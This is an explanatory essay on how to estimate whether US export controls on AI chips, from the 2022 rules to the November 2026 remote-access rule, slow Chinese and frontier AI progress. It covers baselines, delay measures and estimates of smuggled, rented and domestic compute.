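# Does restricting AI chips slow AI progress? How to estimate the effect

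## What has been restricted, and what AI progress is made of

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to build and run the most capable AI models, for both military and civilian purposes. This is a form of compute denial, meaning any policy that limits how much computing power, or "compute", an AI developer can get by buying, renting or making chips. People measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in numbers of chips. To judge whether compute denial slows AI progress, we have to compare China's actual progress with the progress it would have made from the same starting point if its companies had been free to buy the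 chips they wanted. Economists call this unobservable alternative the counterfactual.

Supporters of the controls need an estimate of their effect because the controls also reduce American chipmakers' sales, cause friction with the countries that chips pass through, and give Chinese firms a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. A delay of three years might justify a good deal of this harm, and a delay of three months much less. Critics need the estimate just as much, because anyone who cites a strong Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed is assuming that free access to chips would not have made the model better or brought it sooner. Better enforcement could help if the controls fail because restricted chips reach China through smugglers and intermediaries (leakage), but it would only add to the harm if they fail because extra chips contribute little to progress. The same reasoning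 applies to any limit on the leading developers' compute.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and both training and using the model consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many thousands. The H100, released in 2022 by the American company Nvidia, performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI work. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing speed.

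That unit leaves out the speed of a chip's memory and of its connections to other chips. A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them, and thousands of chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly. If either step is slow, the chip spends part of its time waiting. US rules have targeted processing speed, connections and memory at different times, and Nvidia has more than once designed a chip for China that reduced the restricted property and kept the others.

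Developers use compute in three ways. They run research experiments, mostly small trials to test whether a new method works. They carry out the final training run, which produces the weights of the model they release. They also serve users, since every answer takes computation, called inference. Public figures often cover only the final run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours for training its V3 model of December 2024, excluding earlier research and experiments. Recent models learn partly by producing many attempted answers and adjusting to the scores, so a good part of training now resembles inference. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving current customers and developing a better model.

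More compute improves models in a fairly regular way. Scaling laws describe this empirical pattern. As developers increase model size, data and compute together, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve that developers can forecast from smaller runs. Returns diminish, so each further step of improvement requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount. The effect of a shortfall of 100,000 chips therefore depends on how many chips a developer has, since it could be half of one developer's stock and a twentieth of another's. Scaling laws also only describe prediction error, and useful abilities such as writing software improve much less regularly.

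Algorithmic progress, the other main source of improvement, consists of better methods and better data, which lower the compute needed for a given capability. If a new training method reaches the old result with half the operations, each chip in effect does the work of two. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with a third of its rival's chips and algorithms three times as efficient would have the same effective compute. It is harder to say whether a follower can get into that position, because good methods spread through publications and people changing jobs, and because finding new ones takes experiments that use compute.

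In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers, and sometimes its worked reasoning, and trains its own "student" model to reproduce them. The student learns from solutions that someone else paid to find. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. A developer can also distill a leading rival's model and come closer to the leader than you would expect from its chips alone, although it still needs compute to train the student and serve it to users.

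### The restrictions from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first round of controls on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The round covered advanced chips and computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, and goods for use in supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both a limit on processing and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the same processing speed for AI work but connections of 400 gigabytes a second. An H800 counts as a full H100-equivalent. For about a year, then, the chip control made large Chinese clusters somewhat less efficient but took little processing speed away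 from buyers who accepted the substitutes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with the substitutes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the new rule dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, which is processing performance relative to the area of the chip. Designers could no longer comply by slowing the connections or by replacing one large chip with several small, dense ones. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through third parties, and restricted more machines in a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License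 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied to their foreign subsidiaries.

Two gaps remained. First, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with about 15% of the H100's processing speed and slightly faster memory. It is poor for training but decent for serving users, where the bottleneck is often fetching weights from memory. Second, chips could be rented abroad. The 2023 rule barred unlicensed exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), its text did not expressly cover a data centre in a third country that kept the chips and sold the computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the top importers of AI chips.

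On 2 December 2024 BIS targeted China's own chip production by restricting the inputs to chipmaking. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists new and revised controls on chipmaking equipment, related software and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It also describes a wider claim of authority over goods made outside the United States. The finished H20, which contains high-bandwidth memory, remained on sale.

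Two more rules followed in January 2025. One, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and chip-packaging firms to presume that an advanced chip was controlled unless they could show otherwise.

The other was the AI diffusion rule, a far more ambitious plan to license advanced chips worldwide. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured one, and added a control on the weights of advanced models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the basic quota for a country at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which agreements with the US government could double. Companies had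 until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule therefore never restricted any chips in practice, and an estimate should not count it as a temporary restriction. The earlier controls on China stayed in place. For rented compute, BIS only warned that training models for Chinese companies was a red flag where weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence might be involved.

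Sales of the H20 stopped in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, so low sales after that summer reflect Chinese as well as American policy. An estimate that attributes the whole shortfall to US controls will overstate their effect.

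On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of a much stronger chip, the H200. It has the H100's processing speed and more memory, and by the usual count each one replaces nearly seven H20s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on 13 January 2026, with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. One condition in the Federal Register text is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive of it, a limit that stops rising once US buyers move on to newer chips.

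The opening was also narrower than headlines suggested. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' sites abroad. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The companies could still rent computing power from other owners.

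### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, with the regulatory number RIN 0694-AK50, and it took effect three days later. Remote access means renting chips in a data centre abroad and using them over the network. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for what earlier rules called AI.)

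According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main provision requires a licence to supply controlled chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold comes to about 760 H100s, the figure ChinaTalk also gives. A company renting that many could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. That much computing power was respectable in late 2024, but it is far below what is now needed to work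 at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any developer has reached.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. The rule also covers chips already installed, so an operator that later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs authorisation. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, ninety days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If an operator will not identify its customers, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

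Three other provisions affect the supply of chips:

- Advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the buyer is a US company or belongs to one and the exporter reports the sale monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. The likely reason for the difference is that most of the Middle East already needed licences before this rule.
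- Foundries and packagers lose most of the ways around the 2025 presumption, which The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) quotes as covering logic chips made at "the '16/14 nanometer node' or below" that meet a transistor count. A designer from China, from several other country groups or from the five countries above now generally needs approved or authorised status.
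- Computing for commercial recommender systems is exempt if the parties file a report with BIS. Holland & Knight quote the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products or content.

The recommender exemption could be large. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two biggest data centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Ranking videos is ByteDance's core business, but the same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption's size in practice depends on how BIS checks what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk also reads the rule as leaving out data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects a clarification. Small clusters with no link between them stay below the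 threshold. BIS will decide applications case by case, so an operator above the threshold may still get a licence.

The restriction's start date is also disputed. BIS now says its 2023 wording already covered chips whose main remote user is a Chinese company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules altogether, and had lobbied for a new law giving it the power to restrict remote access. Chinese companies rented computing capacity openly and at scale until November 2026, and ChinaTalk estimates that this made up about a fifth of their compute. For measuring effects, that practice matters more than how a court might read the 2023 wording.

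The rule is interim, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027. Holland & Knight (1 December) and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) describe its terms and mention no amendment.

### Why the controls take effect at different speeds

A limit on remote access can act fastest, because the operator holds the chips and can end a tenant's access in a day. Compute in use can therefore fall outright once the ninety days are over. The size of the drop depends on enforcement and on whether the tenant finds chips elsewhere.

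A ban on chip sales works more slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running. Suppose that China's stock would double every year with free access, and that a perfect ban stops all additions. The ban changes nothing on the first day, but after a year China has half the chips it would have had, and after two years a quarter. Stockpiling before the ban delays the effect, and leakage and domestic production reduce it. Since the H800 remained on sale until the autumn of 2023, the serious limit on processing speed began then and not in October 2022. The foundry provision applies to Chinese designs made abroad, but its effect is also gradual, because chips already in data centres stay and new ones arrive late or not at all.

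Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to have an effect. A factory can keep using the machines it has, so it is affected only when it tries to expand or move to a finer manufacturing process and cannot get the machines it needs. New machines take a long time to install and tune before they produce good chips in quantity, so a machine refused in 2023 may mean fewer chips in 2026 or later. A weak domestic chip industry mattered little to Chinese developers while they could buy Nvidia's chips. As limits on buying and renting chips tighten, their compute depends more on what Chinese factories can make, and therefore on decisions about equipment made years earlier.

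## Choosing the baseline, the outcome and the unit

The controls take effect at very different speeds, so whether they work depends on which controls you mean and by what date. The answer also depends on what you compare them with, whose progress they are meant to slow, and what counts as progress. Two analysts can agree on every number and still reach opposite conclusions because they made these choices differently, often without saying so.

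### Compared with what?

In an invented example, Chinese developers have 60 units of compute today. They would have had 100 if the United States had never imposed any controls, and 70 if it had not added its newest rule. They would have 40 if everyone obeyed the rules as written, because 20 units come from leakage. An analyst could report that the controls have cut China's compute by 40%, that leakage gives China 50% more compute than the rules allow, or that the newest rule has cut China's compute by a seventh. All three are correct, because each uses a different baseline. The 40% figure helps you decide whether to have controls at all, the leakage figure whether to spend more on enforcement, and the seventh whether to keep the newest rule.

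Most people who argue about the controls have a no-controls baseline in mind, but few describe it. One exception is the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than in "a counterfactual without sanctions". On a fixed budget, they can therefore buy about 63% of the compute they could have bought otherwise. The group also puts Chinese spending on AI chips in 2025 at around a quarter of American spending, so on its figures a large gap would remain even without sanctions. In 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern went further, making a deliberately extreme case that the sanctions may hurt but removing them would not change the big picture, because Chinese demand for the chips was weak. That looks less plausible now that ByteDance and Alibaba have applied for 1.12 million H200s.

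The no-controls baseline is easy to get wrong in two ways. One is to treat lifting the controls today as equivalent to never having imposed them. China would still have missed the computing it could have done with the chips it did not buy in 2024. The other is to ignore how others respond to the controls. If Huawei makes more AI chips because Nvidia's are unavailable, those extra chips belong only on the restricted path, so counting only Nvidia's lost sales overstates the loss.

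Comparing the actual situation with full enforcement shows how much leakage weakens the controls. In The Cipher Brief, an expert, Sanders, argues that the chip controls are effective even with today's smuggling, and that the United States could make smuggling negligible, for instance with technology that verifies chips' locations. These claims use different baselines, and you could accept either one and reject the other.

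This comparison also requires agreement on what the rules cover, and there is no agreement about rented chips. ChinaTalk attributes a fifth of Chinese compute to renting. The same chips count as leakage if BIS is right that the 2023 rule already covered them, and as lawful supply if BIS's earlier guidance was right.

The effect of a single rule is usually easier to estimate, because the situations with and without it differ in only one respect. The rule on remote access is an example, though it covers more than rental contracts. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also requires a licence when someone uses the computing power to train models that they then provide to Chinese companies. An estimate based only on cancelled rentals would miss that. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to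 Sell Chips to China*, take the Trump administration's decision to export H200s as given and ask how the United States can keep its total compute ahead. That is a sensible question for an official in 2026, but answering it won't show whether the 2022 controls were worth having.

You also can't add up the effects of single rules to get the effect of the whole policy. Losing access to rented chips in Malaysia would set a Chinese company back far more if it couldn't buy the same chips at home.

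### Whose progress?

If American companies set the frontier, a chip ban can slow China without slowing the frontier. It might advance the frontier slightly, because when chip factories are running at full capacity, chips that China cannot buy are available to American companies. The controls may therefore suit a government that fears Chinese military AI but do very little for someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast everywhere.

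Slowing frontier AI progress requires limiting the leading developers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the effect of slower growth in OpenAI's compute towards the end of the decade, which the company's own spending projections imply. The paper measures capability by "time horizon", the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, developers need compute both to train models and to run experiments that improve algorithms, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This slowdown comes from budgets, but the same calculation would apply to a legal cap. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for missing compute.

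The unit could also be a single AI project or developer instead of a country. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. In its scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%, a ratio of at most two to one. A policy that greatly reduces a country's total compute may barely affect its best-supplied developer.

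### Delay as a distance between two curves

Draw capability against time, with one curve for the path under the policy and one for the path without it, and pick a level of capability L. If the unrestricted path reaches L at time t0 and the restricted path reaches it at t1, the capability delay is

t1 − t0,

the horizontal distance between the two curves at height L. Compute delay has the same definition with compute on the vertical axis. Both come in months or years. A vertical distance, such as "half as many chips" or "eight points lower on a test", is a shortfall, and you can convert it into a delay only if you know how steep the curves are.

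The delay can depend on the level you pick, so a published delay is incomplete without a stated level. If a policy halves a country's compute once and growth then continues at the old pace, the compute delay is the same at every later level. If the policy lowers the growth rate, the delay grows with the level. With growth at half speed, a level that would have taken two years takes four, and one that would have taken five years takes ten. Whitfill and colleagues find this pattern in their forecasts, where the slowdown delays longer tasks more than shorter ones and month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

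Another invented example shows how far the possible answers can differ. A leader has twice the compute of a follower, and both use the same algorithms. Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each double every eight months for both, so effective compute doubles every four months. A policy then halves the follower's compute and leaves the leader's unchanged. The leader reaches capability L on 1 January.

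| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | 2 times | 4 times |
| Date when the follower reaches L | 1 May | 1 September |
| Follower's distance behind the leader | 4 months | 8 months |
| Copies of the same model the follower can run, relative to the leader | one half | one quarter |

The follower needs eight months to regain the chips it lost, so the compute delay is eight months. The capability delay is only four, because algorithms improve while it waits. A supporter can say that the policy doubled the leader's advantage, and a critic can say that it bought four months. Both are right. (The example assumes that having fewer chips does not slow the follower's work on algorithms, which would make the delay longer.)

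In this example, an outside observer would see that the follower is eight months behind but could not tell that the policy caused only four of those months. Real data have the same limitation. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. This is a capability gap, not a capability delay, because neither the American nor the Chinese curve shows how Chinese models would have progressed without controls.

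The gap between Chinese and US models can be defined in more than one way. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's). For Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, the backward-looking gap was about five months and the forward-looking gap was roughly nine to eleven months. Someone arguing that China has nearly caught up is likely to cite the backward-looking gap because it is smaller.

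### How a follower can catch up and stay behind

Which of these outcomes matters depends on the policy's goal. According to an Asia Society essay, US policy since autumn 2022 has been to keep as large a lead as possible over China in certain technologies. By that standard, the outcome that matters is how far China is behind the leader. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, points out that a government may also want to keep China from reaching certain capabilities at all. Better algorithms make this much harder, because reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power every year. Hampton thinks that, even without advanced chips, China could reach the equivalent of a reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order within a few years.

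*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains how a follower can keep reaching the leader's old capabilities without ever catching up. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Improvements like this let more people reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let anyone who keeps spending the same amount reach a higher level, which they call the performance effect. The developer with the most compute also benefits from the performance effect, and reaches new capabilities first.

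The extended version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), gives this a simple formal shape. Slightly simplified, performance p depends on spending i through a function that rises over time:

p = f_t(i), with f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i).

The spending needed to reach a fixed performance p falls from year to year (the access effect), and the performance that a fixed investment i buys rises (the performance effect). An export control reduces the compute that a Chinese company gets for its money, so at any date the company gets less performance from the same spending than it would have without the control. To make up the difference, it has to spend more or wait for efficiency to improve. If it can only wait, the length of the wait is the capability delay.

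The basic model divides developers into three groups with large, medium and small budgets. It assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and that nobody uses an AI model somebody else trained. Pilz and colleagues themselves question these assumptions. In practice, the biggest spenders have increased their budgets fastest and kept some of their methods secret, which widens their lead over other developers. Publishing an AI model's weights narrows that lead at once, since a follower can then run the model without paying to train it. Distillation also narrows the lead.

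The gap also shrinks when performance on a task has an upper limit. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves the leader's results and everyone else catches up, with or without export controls. But when a system's value depends on beating an opponent, as in automated trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

Because of the access effect, a chip ban will usually delay followers in gaining dangerous capabilities and seldom stop them. But the leaders will probably find the same capabilities first, and they can use the delay to prepare defences, for example by finding and fixing software weaknesses before a weaker model can exploit them. A four-month delay has little value unless someone does that work.

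### One good model or many copies

So far, progress has meant the quality of a developer's best model. Lennart Heim, one of the three authors just discussed, thinks this is the wrong measure. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he expected Chinese models to match American ones that year (on Epoch AI's index they did not) and argued that this would matter less than people feared. Training one leading model takes only a fraction of a big company's compute, so a country with few chips can still train one if it makes the project a priority. Heim compares chips to production lines. A firm with few of them can still build one flagship product, but it cannot make many or try out many new designs.

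Heim prefers a measure closer to a headcount. If AI systems work like remote employees, a country's compute limits how many it can employ. He puts the American advantage in total compute at roughly ten to one, although the shares in the same commentary, 77% and 12%, give a ratio of between six and seven to one. Either ratio would make a big difference in drug discovery, logistics or AI research, and a comparison of test scores would not show it. scaling01 also objects that the measured gaps leave out how many copies of a model each side can run and how fast.

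Barath Harithas takes nearly the opposite view in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work.) He argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, not how many chips it has nationally. He thinks it probably can for now, using modified Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and Chinese ones. But he expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and these sources would then no longer be enough. So even with the outcome fixed, his answer depends on the time horizon.

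I don't expect one measure to be enough, because the harms differ. Someone who wants help designing a biological weapon needs one sufficiently good model and a handful of chips to run it. Hampton adds that small specialised models may already be good enough, in which case limits on large clusters do little about that danger. Running a large number of automated programmers takes many chips, so a country with a tenth as many chips as its rivals is at a serious disadvantage even if its best model is as good as theirs. The quality of a country's best model also depends on how many copies it can run if those copies do the research for the next model, since having too few now would make the next model worse.

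Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, looks separately at China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the AI infrastructure market, rather than giving a single verdict. That seems wise, since a control can hold back one of these and leave another unaffected or even help it.

### Reading a published claim

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea that denying China compute can preserve a lead in models, on the grounds that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. This is evidence against predictions that the gap would stay wide. But the passage doesn't estimate the gap without controls, so it doesn't rule out that Chinese models would otherwise be level or ahead by now.

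Some questions to ask of any such claim, from either side:

- What would have happened otherwise? A comparison of China before and after, or of China with the United States, does not answer this.
- Which controls does the claim cover, starting when, and does it assume today's leakage or perfect enforcement?
- Whose progress does it describe: the best Chinese laboratory's, all of China's, or the world frontier's?
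- Does "behind" mean the date of reaching a fixed capability, the distance from the leader, or the number of copies in use?
- If the answer is in months, are they months of compute or of capability, and at what level?
- If it is a ratio or a percentage, how did the author get from there to "slower"?

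## Estimating how much compute the restrictions remove

No company or government publishes how much compute Chinese developers have, or how much they would have had without the restrictions. Researchers have mostly worked on estimating the first amount, because it concerns chips that actually exist.

### Counting by channel

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) adds up the chips that Chinese developers get in four ways. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

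| Channel | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and report their sales. About 86% of that compute arrived after the first controls of October 2022, mostly in chips Nvidia designed to comply with them. H100-equivalents measure only processing speed, so 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice the total for 116,000 H800s. The count leaves out graphics cards made for gaming and design. According to the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms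 bought more than a million of these cards for AI in 2026, because they fall just under the export limits.

Huawei accounts for nearly 80% of the Chinese-made compute. ChinaTalk assumes that Chinese chips meet their published specifications, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know how close the chips come in use.

Smuggled chips are harder to count, so analysts scale up from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that known cases make up about a quarter of all diversion, discounts for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and gets about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Averaging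 the two produces a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch based its rate partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A single case can also change the total. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of a plot at the server maker Supermicro to divert Nvidia chips. Epoch's estimate for the same year is 480,000, largely because it assumes that about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

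For 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assumes that China smuggles in 4% of the chips that US makers plan to produce, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The unit is probably the B300, another Blackwell chip, because 276,000 is 4% of the 6.89 million "B300-equivalents" that Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, quotes as IFP's estimate of US output. At two and a half H100s each, one year of smuggling would bring in about 690,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's estimate for all earlier years combined.

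A rate from one year may not hold in the next. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a ChinaTalk article, calls rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". It estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and considers the lower end likelier. The four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their chips serves Chinese customers. The article lists the known clusters, gives each a range, and multiplies by a factor to account for clusters that nobody has found.

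There are two cross-checks on the total. One is the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which a second analyst estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies do and how many chips that requires, and also got about 2.8 million. The match offers only limited reassurance, because the calculation depends on an assumption about what fraction of its peak speed a chip achieves in practice, and halving that fraction doubles the number of chips.

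The other check uses a Chinese industry official's figures, reported in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. He put China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit, or 1.3 million if they are 8-bit.

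### Why the published shares disagree

In April, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access made up over a third of total compute. In November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth. An Economist article in Hindustan Times cites an IFP estimate of nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing another fifth.

Chinese companies probably did not rent less compute as the year went on, even though these shares fall. ChinaTalk's November model has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in rented clusters, a little more than in April. If that is a fifth of the total, China has around 6 million, more than twice the April figure. IFP's numbers, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives as 1 million rented out of 4.6 million, lie in between. The estimates of rented compute therefore agree to within about 20%, while the estimates of the total differ by a factor of two.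 Part of the increase in the total since April must be real growth and part a change of method. An estimate of how much compute a rule on renting can remove should therefore start from the quantity rented and ignore the share.

Data centres under construction provide firmer evidence, since large buildings and their power supplies are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks sites in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam. According to ChinaTalk, the sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If Chinese companies use most of that, they were renting closer to half a million H100-equivalents than a million at the start of the year, and the April estimate was probably too high. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the tracked overseas compute with links to Chinese tenants, so one wrong guess about who rents a building there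 would change the estimate considerably.

### Chips that can work together

Because the chips that train a model have to exchange results constantly, a hundred sites with 500 chips each cannot replace one site with 50,000. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* explains why China had idle data centres during a chip shortage. China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, but many went to companies and local governments with little expertise, which put them in scattered, poorly built centres that developers did not want to use. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also calls the allocation of chips to companies wasteful. Things have improved since, and the Chinese official counts 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

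Rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. When ChinaTalk counts only compute that can train the most advanced models, the rented share rises from a fifth to a third. If the 1.2 million rented chips are a third of the usable total, that total is about 3.6 million, roughly 40% less than the 6 million chips China has in all.

In April, ChinaTalk said that Chinese developers probably could not use rented compute for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. It has since changed its position. A reader objected that distance should not matter much, and the objection seems right. The chips in a cluster exchange results inside the building, so the developer only has to send the data and fetch the finished model. In 2025, four Chinese engineers carried their training data to Malaysia on hard drives in their suitcases.

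Evidence about individual models also suggests that the best chips matter more than the totals imply. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled the chips. According to Expansión, two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. A person with knowledge of Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, told Reuters that computing capacity in China could not make up for the loss of the company's overseas rentals (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

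Chips outside large clusters can still serve users and run small experiments, which leaves the large clusters free for training. An analyst therefore needs separate counts of all chips and of chips in large clusters. The same discount applies to the estimate of compute under free trade, because local governments would have wasted some chips then too.

### What Chinese companies would have bought

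How many chips a company buys depends on how many it wants, how many it can pay for and how many each government lets through. The tightest limit decides:

purchases = min(demand, budget, US limit, Chinese limit)

An American restriction removes compute only where the American limit is the lowest of the four.

The best evidence of demand is the applications for 1.12 million H200s that BIS returned to ByteDance and Alibaba. If BIS had approved them all and the two companies had kept renting compute as before, China's total would have been 5.7 million H100-equivalents instead of IFP's 4.6 million. By this estimate, that one refusal removed a fifth of China's potential compute. The estimate could be too high, because applying takes little effort and companies with their own data centres would rent less. It could also be too low, because other companies wanted chips too and buyers with a free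 choice would have ordered Blackwells.

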